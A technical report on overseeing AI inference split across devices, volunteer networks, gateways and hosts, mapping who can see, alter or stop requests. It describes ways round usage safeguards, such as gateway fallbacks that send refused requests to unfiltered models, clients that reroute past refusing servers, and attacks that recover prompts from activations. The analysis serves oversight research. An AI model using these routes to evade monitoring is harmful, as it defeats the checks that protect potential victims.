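# Oversight and monitoring when AI inference is split across many devices and operators

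## How inference is split, and what central monitoring relied on

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer. When someone uses a large language model, one company usually runs the machines, receives each request as readable text, sends back the answer and keeps an account for the customer. Oversight of how people use these models developed around this arrangement. The provider can check a request before answering it, review a customer's history and close the account.

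Other ways of running a model spread those powers over many parties, or leave them with nobody. Volunteers pool graphics cards over the internet, so that no single machine holds the whole model. Laptops run smaller models with no provider involved. Companies resell access to models that other companies run. Overseeing such a system requires knowing how the computation is divided and who has each part. Four roles recur in these systems. The developer made the model, a host runs all or part of it, a gateway passes requests on to hosts, and the user sends the requests. One firm can fill several roles.

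### From text to tokens and back

Software first splits a request into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists one layer at a time, using the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. The lists passed from one layer to the next are called activations. After the last layer, an output head converts the activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the stack again to produce the next one.

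Cut the stack into $K$ stages, each a run of consecutive layers, and the model becomes a chain of functions:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=H\big(S_K(\cdots S_2(S_1(E(x_1,\dots,x_t)))\cdots)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the embedding, $S_1$ to $S_K$ are the stages and $H$ is the output head. The output of $E$ is $h_0$, and the output of stage $k$ is $h_k$. If different machines hold different stages, the activations $h_k$ have to travel between them. The stages work on lists of numbers, and only $E$ and $H$ handle tokens.

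Each layer also needs information from earlier tokens, so each stage keeps a cache of intermediate results for them. Inference therefore has two phases (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Parallax*). In prefill, the whole prompt goes through in one pass and fills the caches. In decoding, each pass produces one token, and only the newest token's activations need to move between stages. For a model the size of GPT-3, that is just 24 KiB per token (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*).

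The catch is the number of trips, since every token has to go down the whole chain before the next can start. The cost model of Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, gives the time for one pass as

$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(c_k+\lambda_k+\frac{B\,d}{b_k}\Big)$$

where $c_k$ is the computing time at stage $k$, $\lambda_k$ the delay of the link that follows it, $b_k$ that link's bandwidth, $d$ the size of one request's activations and $B$ the number of requests processed together. For a single conversation the last term is tiny: 24 KiB takes about 2 milliseconds at 100 Mbit/s, while a message between continents takes tens of milliseconds however fast the line. For large batches the last term takes over. So a network of distant machines makes a poor chatbot and a tolerable batch processor,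 which says something about what people will use it for.

### Who can hold which piece

| Arrangement | Embedding $E$ and output head $H$ | Stages $S_1$ to $S_K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | One company | The same company |
| Layers shared among independent machines | The user's machine, in the classic design | Several unrelated operators |
| Device and cloud | The user's device | First and last layers on the device, the middle in the cloud |
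| Whole model on a device | The user's device | The user's device |
| Federated inference | Each organization has its own | Each organization has its own |
| Gateways and hosts | The host at the end of the line | The same host; gateways hold no part of the model |
| Computation hidden from its host | The host's machine, in isolated hardware | The same isolated hardware |

Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022, *PETALS*) built Petals, the classic design for sharing layers, to solve a memory problem. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights that anyone could download, needed 352 GB of graphics memory. That meant 44 cards with 8 GB each, or 22 if the weights were compressed to 8 bits. The cheaper alternative, streaming the weights from ordinary memory for every pass, took at least 5.5 seconds per token. Few researchers had the hardware to do better alone, but many had one or two cards.

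In Petals, the user runs a client that keeps $E$ and $H$, less than 3% of BLOOM's weights, while other people's servers hold the stages. Each server lists its layers in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants maintain together without a central machine. A new server takes on whichever stretch of layers is the bottleneck. The client pings servers to find the fastest chain that covers every layer, then sends its activations through that chain.

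Volunteers switch their machines off without warning, so the client also stores what it sent to each stage. When a server disconnects, the client finds another with the same layers and replays the past inputs to it. In a 2023 test on a smaller version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion weights, Borzunov and colleagues made 1% of transfers fail. Generation of 1,024 tokens still ran at 2.17 steps per second, whereas the usual method of starting over did not finish within an hour. Because servers can be replaced during generation, one answer can pass through more machines than there are stages, and the set of machines can change partway through a sentence.

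Petals ran BLOOM-176B at 0.83 steps per second on 14 real servers across Europe and North America, which is the source of the "about one step per second" that people quote for it. A 400-token answer would take about eight minutes at that speed. In tests with three data-center GPUs on a simulated network, Petals ran at 1.71 steps per second on a fast link, 1.66 with the bandwidth cut to a tenth, and 1.23 when the round-trip delay was also raised to 100 milliseconds. Three GPUs inside one server reached 2.46. Splitting the model over a slow network therefore roughly halved the speed, and old and mixed hardware accounted for the rest of the slowdown.

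Petals also came with a chat website, whose server ran the client on visitors' behalf. Visitors typed text into a page without running $E$ or $H$ themselves, so the website was a gateway to a decentralized network. Clients could also attach their own small trained additions to the model. Some of these reach the servers looking like any other activations, so the model that answers may differ slightly from the one the servers' owners think they are hosting.

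Later systems kept the basic design and worked on scheduling. Parallax places layers so that each chain of machines is short and stays within one region, then picks a chain for each request using delay measurements that every machine republishes every second or two. Two requests from the same person can therefore take different routes. Tong and colleagues report that Parallax handled 0.40 requests per second on the open model Qwen3-32B, against 0.11 for an earlier system, HexGen. They describe the nodes as volunteer machines, but the test ran on seven high-end gaming cards in data centers with about 10 milliseconds between machines, much better network conditions than home broadband.

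BloomBee, an extension of Petals, is designed to work over slow networks. Chen and colleagues first ran Petals with a 30-billion-weight LLaMA model on three machines in one data center, then on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication rose from 18% of the time to 57%. By compressing activations and overlapping transfers with computation, BloomBee reached 67 tokens per second on links limited to 20 Mbit/s, 1.76 times the speed of Petals. That total was spread across 32 simultaneous requests, so each received only about two tokens per second, and BloomBee is intended for offline work such as processing document collections. Together, the three gaming cards could still produce nearly six million tokens a day. The delay would be acceptable for generating spam overnight, though the models in these tests were old.

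Mesh LLM, an open-source project of 2026, is closer to something an office might install. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes three ways to serve a request: on the user's own machine, on another member's machine that already has the model loaded, or split by layers across several machines. There is no central server, only two relays for machines that cannot reach each other directly, and a public key identifies each node. According to the documentation, splitting is a last resort, and machines with a delay above 80 milliseconds may send requests but not take part in a split. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, every node gets the shared trunk and a subset of the "experts" and answers by itself, so no activations cross the network. Models on different nodes can also query each other while answering, and the caller gets a single reply that doesn't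 show that several models contributed.

Splitting inference no longer depends on one make of hardware. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) does it with the graphics units built into ordinary Intel PCs. The reasons people give for splitting inference go beyond memory and cost. McKelvey objects that customers of hosted models do not control when the models change, where the data goes or what the bill will be. Governments have a similar worry. *OpenTela*, by Yao, Jiang and colleagues, starts from "sovereign AI" programs that aim to serve models on infrastructure they control.

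Splitting a model between a device and a cloud serves a different purpose, which is to protect privacy. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system for hospitals, law firms and defense contractors that want a bigger model than they can run but are not allowed to send their text to a cloud company. The system keeps $E$, $H$, the first two layers and the last two layers of the 32-layer model Mistral 7B on a local graphics card, where they take up 2 GB. The other 28 layers run in the cloud. The local machine sends about 8 KB per token to the cloud and receives the same amount back. With a round trip of 80 milliseconds, the system produced about nine tokens per second, fast enough to read along with. The text stays on site, but the activations sent to the cloud can reveal part of it.

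The simplest arrangement is to run the whole model on the user's own machine. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues point to the growing market for PCs with built-in AI accelerators, and cite faster responses and better privacy as advantages. Running the model locally also avoids per-request charges and works without a network connection. However, the model has to be small enough to fit in one machine's memory.

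In federated inference, several organizations, such as hospitals, each run a complete inference chain on their own records, without splitting a model between them. They combine only the results, perhaps by a vote or an average, because law or competition stops them from pooling the data. This differs from the better-known federated learning, in which the participants jointly train a model. Singh and colleagues note that federated learning still has a central coordinator. A federated inference system may well have one too, but that coordinator handles the results, not the records or prompts behind them.

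When requests go through a chain of gateways and hosts, the model stays in one piece, but each request passes through more operators to reach it. A user writes to an app, the app's maker buys access from a reseller, and the reseller forwards the request to whichever host is cheapest that day. App makers use resellers mostly for convenience, since one account and one bill cover many models. Even without resellers, a model's developer and host can be separate firms. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centers and says that OpenAI receives neither the prompts nor the answers.

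Finally, a host can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation so that the machine's owner cannot read or change it. Customers choose this when they need to run a large model on someone else's machine but do not want to trust the owner. The 2022 Petals paper named such hardware as a possible solution to the system's privacy problem.

### How a central provider monitors use

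Large providers publish a fair amount about their monitoring, and their methods are similar enough to describe together.

Central monitoring links each request to a customer's account through the key sent with it. Microsoft, for instance, tags each request with the customer's resource ID. This assumes that someone can answer for what each account does. The assumption was always weak for business customers, because one key may serve a million people. According to Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*, the monitoring can single out abusive individuals only if the customer sends information about its users along with the requests. Anthropic likewise invites customers to pass on scrambled user IDs, and says this lets it pinpoint violations more precisely. If a customer sends no user information, the provider knows which customer a request came from but not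 which user.

Central monitoring also relied on content checks. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the completed answer through classifiers, models that sort text into allowed and harmful categories. Anthropic uses versions of its own model, Claude, as classifiers and runs several at a time, each looking for one type of harm. These checks require the whole text in readable form, and every request must pass through them. In the notation above, they belong before $E$ and after $H$, and the provider can put them there because it holds both.

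Checking each request separately misses a good deal of misuse, because many requests are harmless on their own, so providers keep records. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Microsoft scores customers on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behavior looks deliberate, and it treats repeated attempts to get around the safeguards as a sign of intent. This monitoring depends on one party receiving the customer's full history and having permission to store it.

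That permission already does not cover every customer. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of the logs, an arrangement it calls Zero Data Retention in its stricter form. Those customers then become responsible for making sure their own users follow the rules. OpenAI still retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw the arrangement for particular models when it needs to investigate severe risks. Microsoft offers a similar opt-out and concedes that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

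Review begins when enough automated signals accumulate. At Microsoft, another AI model usually reviews a sample of the flagged material first. If that model is not confident enough, an authorized employee reads the text from a secured workstation after a manager approves the access. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. The process depends on having a readable copy of the text and on reviewers working for someone who can act on what they find.

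The last step is to cut the customer off. Microsoft normally emails the customer first and gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem. Anthropic reserves the right to warn customers or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. It banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals, roughly one for every 29 bans, and about 11% of them succeeded, overturning 42,000 bans. The low number of appeals could mean that most bans were right, or that people found it easier to open a new account than to appeal. The totals are a poor measure of how much misuse stopped, because they count accounts rather than people and include breaches of the rules on supported regions. A ban works only while the company controls access to the model, so it has no effect on someone who has downloaded the weights.

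### Many machines, one operator

Running a model on more than one machine does not by itself prevent monitoring. Large models have run on many machines for years because they do not fit on one. Borzunov and colleagues explain that engineers commonly divide each layer among the processors inside a server and give different layers to different servers. The chain of functions is the same as in Petals, but one company owns the whole chain, receives the input text and sends out the output, so every monitoring step described above still works.

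Distance makes no difference to oversight either. Customers who choose Microsoft's "Global" option let it process their prompts in any region where the model is available. Microsoft still applies its abuse monitoring and stores the data for that monitoring in the region the customer picked. A request sent across an ocean this way is under closer oversight than one sent between two Petals volunteers in the same city.

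The assumptions behind central monitoring no longer hold when control is divided among operators. When Microsoft hosts a model for OpenAI, control moves from the developer to the host, but a single company still has it and does the monitoring. In a public Petals network, no participant has all the powers that central monitoring relied on. A volunteer who runs the middle layers has no customer account to look up and no text to classify. The server keeps its cache only while the session lasts, so there is no history to score and nothing for a reviewer to read. A decentralized network can keep some of these powers if its members want them. For example, a private Mesh LLM network admits only machines with an invitation, so whoever issues the invitations can choose which machines join.

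Suspension is the hardest to rebuild in an open network. A volunteer can refuse to serve a client, but the Petals client is built to cope with unreliable volunteers and handles a refusal like any other failure to answer. It removes the server from its list, finds another with the same layers and continues.

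## Working out who can see, change and stop what

Before choosing any monitoring tool, whoever oversees a split system has to find out which of the central provider's powers are left and who has them. That means going through the parties one at a time:

1. List everyone who controls a machine, a key or a piece of software that a request passes through, and add the model's developer. Go by owner. An operator with three servers in the chain is one party.
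2. For each party, record whether it can see the user's identity, the request, the activations, the answer and the weights.
3. Record whether the party can alter the computation without the user being able to tell from the answer, and whether it can stop the computation.
4. Wherever a party can stop it, ask what the user can do next. A refusal that sends the user to another host is worth much less than one that ends the matter.

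In an open network, nobody can name everyone who belongs on the list. SwarmLLM, an open-source program for pooling machines, connects a new node to its public network on first run, without any configuration. A machine that joins Parallax declares an identifier and its memory capacity, according to Tong and colleagues, but neither reveals who owns it. The list therefore has to use positions, such as "holder of a middle stage", and cover every machine that might fill them.

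It also helps to record separately what each party receives and what its policy lets it keep. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out that users of cloud-hosted models have to send their prompts verbatim. A provider that promises to log nothing therefore still receives every prompt in full. That promise matters, but the provider can change it without changing the system.

### The visibility table

The table applies the procedure to the arrangements described so far. Layer sharing appears twice because the result depends on who holds the embedding table $E$ and the output head $H$. "Request" and "answer" mean readable text. Activations have a separate column, although *Hidden No More* reports recovering prompts from them almost perfectly when the model's weights are public.

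| Arrangement | Party | User's identity | Request | Activations | Answer | Weights | Can alter | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | Provider | Customer account | Yes | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes, and can close the account |
| Shared layers, user holds both ends | User's client | Own | Yes | Yes | Yes | $E$ and $H$ | Yes | Yes |
| | Operator of any stage | Network address at most | No | Yes | No | Its layers | Yes | Until the client finds a replacement |
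| Shared layers, hosts hold the ends | First operator | Network address at most | Yes | Yes | Yes | $E$ and its layers | Yes | Until someone replaces it |
| | Middle operator | Neighboring machines | No | Yes | No | Its layers | Yes | Until someone replaces it |
| | Last operator | Neighboring machines | No | Yes | Yes | Its layers and $H$ | Yes | Until someone replaces it |
| Device and cloud | User's device | Own | Yes | Yes | Yes | $E$, $H$, outer layers | Yes | Yes |
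| | Cloud company | Customer account | No | Yes | No | Middle layers | Yes | Yes, and can close the account |
| Whole model on a device | User | Own | Yes | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| | Developer | No | No | No | No | Its own copy | No | No |
| Federated inference | Each organization | Its own users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own model | Its own result | Its own part |
| | Coordinator | The organizations | No | No | Results only | None | The combined result | The combining step |
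| Gateways and hosts | Gateway | Its own customer | Yes | No | Yes | None | Yes | Yes, for its own customers |
| | Host | The gateway's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | The request, but not the user |
| Computation hidden from its host | Machine's owner | Customer account or address | No | No | No | Not if encrypted | No | Yes, by switching it off |

Almost every operator who runs part of the computation can also change its results. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that some Petals servers may return false results, either to influence other people's outputs or, if the network ever pays for work, to collect the payment without doing the work. Isolated hardware prevents the machine's owner from changing results, as long as the isolation isn't breached.

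The table's rows for on-device models need checking against the actual machine. No cloud provider receives the prompt, but it can remain in the machine's memory after use. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes recovering prompt text from the memory of ordinary local software after inference had finished, in all 200 controlled trials across four model families. The same paper cites internet surveys that found local model servers open to anyone who connected. The table should treat an "on-device" model with an open port as a hosted service, even if nobody meant to run one.

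### An example with numbers

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 blocks (the repeated layers of the stack), a width of 8,192 and activations stored at 16 bits. In this example, four machines hold 20 blocks each, and the client keeps $E$ and $H$. The Kempner Institute's *Parallelism recipes* offers the same split as an option for training a model of this size when memory is tight.

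The width is the number of values in each token's list, and 16 bits are two bytes, so every token crosses a boundary as

$$8{,}192\times 2 = 16{,}384\ \text{bytes}$$

and a prompt of 2,000 tokens as

$$2{,}000\times 16{,}384 = 32{,}768{,}000\ \text{bytes}\approx 32.8\ \text{MB}.$$

At around four characters per token, the prompt is about 8 KB of text. The operator of machine 2 therefore receives about 4,000 times as much data as the user typed, none of it text. The transfer takes 2.6 seconds on a 100 Mbit/s line. A 500-token answer then adds about 8.2 MB, sent one token at a time. Borzunov and colleagues report that Petals halves these figures by compressing activations before sending them, without noticeably changing the output.

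Without compression, the operator can still work out the exact length of the prompt by dividing the size of the first transfer by 16,384, and the length of the answer by counting the passes that follow. The operator also knows when the data arrived and from which address. It could therefore notice a client sending 2,000-token prompts all night, but not tell whether the client was translating novels or writing phishing emails. The client, which holds both ends, has all the text. If the user runs that client, only the user can check the content directly.

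For monitoring, who holds the embedding table and the output head matters more than how many pieces the model is in. Data-center software commonly puts the embedding table on the first machine and the output head on the last, as in Together AI's *Pipeline Parallelism*. The client sends token numbers to machine 1, whose operator can turn them back into text with the model's public vocabulary. That operator also sees the answer, because each new token has to return to the start of the chain before the next pass. Machine 4's operator sees the answer but not the prompt, and the operators of machines 2 and 3 see the same activations as before. The four machines still have the same owners, but someone other than the user can now run a content check.

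Whether an operator can stop the computation depends on how many other machines hold the same blocks. If only machine 2 has blocks 21 to 40, its operator can halt the model for everybody. If five machines have them, their operators must all refuse a client to cut it off. Even that may not work in Petals, where servers periodically check whether switching to other layers would raise the network's total speed. When everyone serving a stretch of layers leaves, other machines take it over. The check measures capacity, not refusals, so five operators who stayed online and refused one client might succeed until a sixth joined.

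### Three separate losses

A central provider could read requests, refuse them and identify their senders. The table separates the losses of these three powers, which people often treat as one problem ("decentralized AI cannot be monitored").

An arrangement can lose monitoring, enforcement of usage policy or attribution without losing the other two. It loses monitoring when nobody except the user can see both the request and the answer. It loses enforcement when no party can block the answer by refusing to take part. It loses attribution when nobody can connect an output to the person who asked for it and to the model, machine and operator that produced it.

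When a hospital keeps the outer layers of its model and rents the middle layers from a cloud company, only monitoring is lost. The cloud company has a contract with the hospital, knows which layers it ran and when, and can close the account. But it does not see readable text that would show whether the staff are asking about drug doses or nerve agents. It can still act on a complaint backed by evidence from elsewhere.

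Enforcement can fail at a gateway even when all the traffic stays readable. OpenRouter resells access to many models, and its *Model Fallbacks* documentation explains how a customer can list several in order of preference. If the first model is down, is overloaded or refuses on moderation grounds, the gateway automatically tries the next. The documentation's example lists a Claude model and then MythoMax, a 13-billion-weight open model. Another OpenRouter guide recommends "try an unfiltered model" as the remedy for a moderation refusal. LiteLLM, which companies use to build their own gateways, has a separate fallback setting for content-policy errors, described in *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*.

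In these cases the host that refused has read the request, the gateway knows its customer, and the user gets an answer anyway. A host that counts its refusals as harm prevented therefore overstates how much it has prevented. There are innocent reasons to want an answer after a refusal, since filters also block harmless requests. The gateway could restore the lost safeguard by checking the request itself before passing it on.

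Attribution can be lost on its own. Suppose a gateway sends all its traffic to one host under a single key and keeps no record of its customers. The host can read each request, and its refusals are effective because the gateway has no other host to use. But nobody can tell which customer sent a request. This also weakens enforcement, because the host can refuse a request but cannot ban its sender without cutting off every customer of the gateway.

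Hu and Rong (2026) make a similar division in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*. An "accountability gap" exists when nobody can identify a responsible person or organization, and an "incapacitation gap" exists when even an identified one cannot change the running system. The gaps correspond roughly to attribution and enforcement, and Hu and Rong also argue that either gap can occur without the other. Their closest counterpart to monitoring is detectability, which isolated hardware can remove even for the machine's administrator.

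Hu and Rong's example of incapacitation is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. A court sentenced its co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024, and the program kept running. Hu and Rong take this as evidence that acting against the people behind a system may have no effect on the system. But they also cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the volume of transactions because intermediaries complied. To me, this seems to support a weaker conclusion, which is that a system nobody can switch off may still depend on parties who can make it harder to use.

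When users run their own clients on an open Petals network, oversight is weakened in three ways. Server operators don't see the text, a client can reroute a refused request to another server, and an address may not lead to a person.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference and rates how ready each one is. Six monitor, seven verify that the monitoring evidence is true, and seven enforce rules. The paper draws on four commercial providers' documentation as of May 22, 2026. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail, and Amazon's Bedrock in less detail.

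The ratings run from "currently deployable" to "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". Where the evidence was uncertain, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Ansari rated fifteen mechanisms as currently deployable. Attestation from isolated hardware and classifying workloads by which "experts" a model activates were rated near-term. Mathematical proofs of inference and hardware certificates for each output were rated as requiring R&D, and metering the energy of each request was rated speculative.

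"Deployable" here means only that a major provider already uses the commercial technology in production, perhaps for billing, without implying that the mechanism would satisfy a regulator or withstand someone trying to defeat it. Ansari assesses resistance separately, rating each mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable for twelve combinations of role and capability. There are four roles (developer, deployer, user and a person who fine-tunes the model) and three levels of capability. The deployer role covers hosts, because a deployer is whoever serves the model.

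| Adversary | Adequate at low capability | At medium capability | At high capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuner | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Developer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers for developers and fine-tuners are low partly because Ansari marks some mechanisms, which were never meant for them, as not applicable. This doesn't explain the deployer's low numbers. Against a medium-capability deployer, only attestation from isolated hardware and the signing of tool calls (an AI agent's requests to outside software) are adequate. Against a state, attestation, signing and rate limits are partial, and seventeen other mechanisms are inadequate. A state can run the model on its own machines, outside the platform whose filters, meters and accounts those seventeen use.

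That explanation applies to smaller actors than the table suggests, because states are not the only ones that can leave the platform. Hu and Rong mention a Mac Mini running a compressed model with 27 billion weights, and a Petals volunteer is outside any commercial platform from the start. For models small enough to run at home, or for a network that pools home machines, the zero in the last column is a better guide than the nine in the first. Even the partial credit for rate limits depends on a deployer having to cross a platform's boundary to reach commercial scale, and an open network has no such boundary.

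Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, is a different threat. It can remove safety behavior built into the weights, so Ansari rates output filtering inadequate against a medium-capability fine-tuner. But retraining does not remove controls outside the model, such as a separate filter, an account limit or a suspension. Ansari acknowledges that these controls can survive but deliberately gives no credit for them in the ratings. Someone who controls both the weights and the serving software can remove the built-in safety behavior and the outside controls.

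The evidence for the ratings is limited. A second rater repeated seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. The agreement score was 0.74 when weighted for the size of the disagreements and 0.53 unweighted, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nobody repeated the adversary ratings, and a few of them look odd. For example, token counting is rated inadequate against a weak deployer but partial against a stronger one. Ansari also searched the providers' documentation by keyword instead of reading it in full, and the Amazon evidence comes from one guide of roughly 4,800 pages. I trust the broad decline from users to deployers more than any single rating.

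The larger limit for this subject is coverage, because the ratings describe commercial providers. Ansari treats local models and independently hosted open weights as gaps. The mechanism called "distributed-inference monitoring" records the region where a provider admitted and routed a request, not the hardware that ran it. Anthropic's version is a setting whose values are "us" and "global". OpenAI has no built-in equivalent on its standard platform, but eligible customers can choose a region for their projects.

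Ansari rates this mechanism deployable, but later argues that it cannot be deployed without chips that attest their own location. These claims can both be true only if "deployable" refers only to the regional record. If the four machines in the 80-block example were in four countries, even that record would require someone to collect each machine's region and trust what its operator reported.

### When the host is untrusted or absent

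Ansari sorts the mechanisms by purpose, but sorting the fifteen deployable ones by their assumptions is more useful for judging a split system.

| Mechanisms | Precondition | If the host is untrusted | If there is no host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens; counting cached and reasoning tokens | The operator reports its own meter honestly | It can misreport, though a client can count its own tokens | Only the user can count |
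| Account identity and tracing; licensing; rate limits; suspension | Every request passes through one account system | They work at a gateway that users cannot avoid | Lost |
| Output filtering | Someone trusted runs the filter on readable text | The host can turn it off | The user can turn it off |
| Permissions for agents' actions; isolating their tools | Someone trusted controls the tools | They work if the tools run elsewhere | Outside services can still refuse the agent |
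| Recording the region; restricting the region | The operator is truthful about where it computes | It can misreport | No provider to report or restrict |
| Signing tool calls | A trusted party holds the signing key | Works if the host cannot get the key | No provider to sign |
| Reporting evaluations | The running model is the tested one | The host can swap it | The user can modify it |
| Logging sources; exposing reasoning | The operator passes on genuine records | It can withhold or forge them | Only the user has them |

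The account-based mechanisms are the most likely to keep working when the host is untrusted, because someone other than the host can run them. A gateway can identify customers, limit them and cut them off even when it has no control over the machines behind it. Gateways can also add oversight. On Vertex AI, Google uses its own classifier to check images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's checks. For certain advanced models, it also logs prompts and answers for 60 days, whatever the model's developer does. Ansari's comparison of who could govern inference lists ten mechanisms as main levers for cloud platforms and marketplaces, more than for national regulators, groups of countries or industry bodies.

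All ten depend on traffic going through the platform. A user who can reach the same open-weight model through another gateway, or directly through a public network, can bypass them just by changing a setting. The question in step 4 of the procedure therefore applies to the gateway itself.

Of the five mechanisms that Ansari does not rate as deployable, three (attestation, output certificates and mathematical proofs) are meant to replace trust in what the host reports. They can help establish what ran, but not whether the request was acceptable. The other two, logging a model's active experts and metering its energy use, have the same weakness as token counting because the host supplies the readings.

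When a model runs on the user's own machine, no one else holds the account, the filter or the log. Ansari concludes that such use has "no shared monitoring substrate at all" and points to controls on the chips instead. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* proposes that providers declare the largest amount of reasoning a model may do per call, but this applies only where a provider controls the infrastructure. For open-weight models, the paper substitutes disclosure on the model card, the document published with the weights. The card can show how much reasoning the developer allowed in testing, but the downloader decides how much to allow when running the model.

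## Checking content when each host sees only part of the computation

A central provider has both the input and output text, so it can check content before the first layer and after the last. When several parties run the model, each point where a check could run may be controlled by a different party, and the check works only if that party runs it and reports the result honestly.

### Where a check can go

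| Place | What the check reads | Who must cooperate | What a dishonest party could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Request and answer | Whoever controls the client | The real request, by showing the check another one |
| Gateway | Request and answer | The gateway's operator | Requests it never checked, and its alerts |
| Middle host | Activations | The host, and a client that sends them unaltered | The host its alerts, the client the original activations |
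| Exit | Answer | Whoever holds the output head $H$ | Its alerts, while releasing the answer |
| Combiner in federated inference | Members' results | The combiner and every member | Members the requests, the combiner individual results |

Whoever controls the client can remove a check placed there, just as a phone's owner can remove a guard model, but the user doesn't always control the client. If a hospital keeps the outer layers on its own machine, as Cunningham proposes, its IT department can put a text filter there that staff cannot switch off. The cloud company running the middle layers would have to trust the hospital to do this.

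A gateway can check text for people who don't run their own client, such as visitors to the Petals chat website. Outsiders cannot tell whether the gateway checked every request, or whether it forwarded the same text that it checked.

The host that holds the output head can check the answer without seeing the request. This helps against disguised requests, because an answer that supplies malware has to contain it, even if the request used a harmless pretext. The host must score each token before releasing it, or the user will have read the answer before the alert. An answer can also be ambiguous without the request, as with "Yes, double the dose", which may be sound medical advice or help for a poisoner.

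A host that runs only the middle layers of a model receives no text. In a split like the one in *RAC* (2026), a paper on compressing the traffic between the parts, this host can check only the activations that enter and leave its layers. To check text, it would have to run a filter in isolated hardware, on text that the host itself cannot read.

In federated inference, the combiner receives only what the members send. If they send written answers, it can run a guard model on each. If they send only votes or probabilities, it has little to check, because a "yes" from one hospital does not reveal the question. In that case the members have to check requests themselves, and the combiner's operator has to trust that they did.

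Combining results can also override a member's safeguard. Suppose three members' models each give a probability that the reply should be a refusal, and the combiner averages them. One model has a strict safeguard and gives 0.9, while the other two each give 0.1. The average is about 0.37, so the system answers. The combiner could treat any refusal as a veto, but then one overcautious or dishonest member could block answers for everybody. A dishonest combiner could drop the refusals and report only the final result. Members could catch this by requiring it to show them every member's result, but they would lose some privacy.

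### How much of the prompt activations reveal

Activations are long lists of numbers that a person can't read, but they still contain the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. It also gives a method for recovering the exact prompt from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. Oversight depends on how much a host with ordinary means can recover, and on whether the client can prevent it.

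The operator of the first server in a classic Petals chain can recover the input tokens with a table lookup. The server receives $h_0$, the output of the embedding table, which is public for an open-weight model, and each token has its own entry in that table.

Recovering the prompt is harder for servers further along the chain. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) tests an attack from such servers on a local Petals network. The attacker runs one server and, like anyone on Petals, can also run a client. The attacker sends their own text through the network and trains a small classifier to identify tokens from the activations that reach the server, without needing weights from the other hosts. This works because each token's activations depend mostly on that token and much less on the ones before it. When the training text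 came from the same source as the victims' prompts, the classifier recovered more than 90% of tokens at every depth tested, in Phi-3.5, Llama-3.2, GPT-2 and BERT.

In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) gave the host all of the model's weights, as it would have for any open-weight model. The client ran the first five blocks itself. The host recovered over 98% of the prompt tokens with every Qwen3 model tested, the largest of which had 30 billion weights, and 92% to 99% with the Falcon3 models. The prompts were short, averaging 36 tokens for general questions and 112 for medical ones.

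Cunningham got much lower figures on Mistral 7B, with a simpler attacker that lacked the weights of the local layers.

| Study | Model | Layers before the host | What the host had | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Phi-3.5, 32 layers | 1, 17, 32 | About 73 million tokens of its own queries | 97%, 84%, 81% |
| Luo and colleagues | Phi-3.5, 32 layers | 1, 17, 32 | About 32,000 tokens of its own queries | 92%, 40%, 14% |
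| Fan and Wang | Qwen3-30B | 5 | All weights | Over 99% |
| Cunningham | Mistral 7B, 32 layers | 2, 4, 6, 8 | About 880 training examples | 59%, 44%, 45%, 35% |

These figures differ more because of the attacker's resources than because of where the model is split. Cunningham's attacker looked at each token separately, and its accuracy varied by about ten percentage points between runs. Cunningham calls the result a lower bound. The result also assumes that the cloud company does not have the local layers, but anyone can download those of the published Mistral 7B. A hospital using the public model should plan for results closer to Fan and Wang's.

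Luo and colleagues reported that their classifier scored 90% on other models, but it scored only 43% when Fan and Wang ran it on Qwen3-8B. Researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, which may account for some of the difference. Fan and Wang's own method reached 99.5% on the same model, so the prompt was recoverable.

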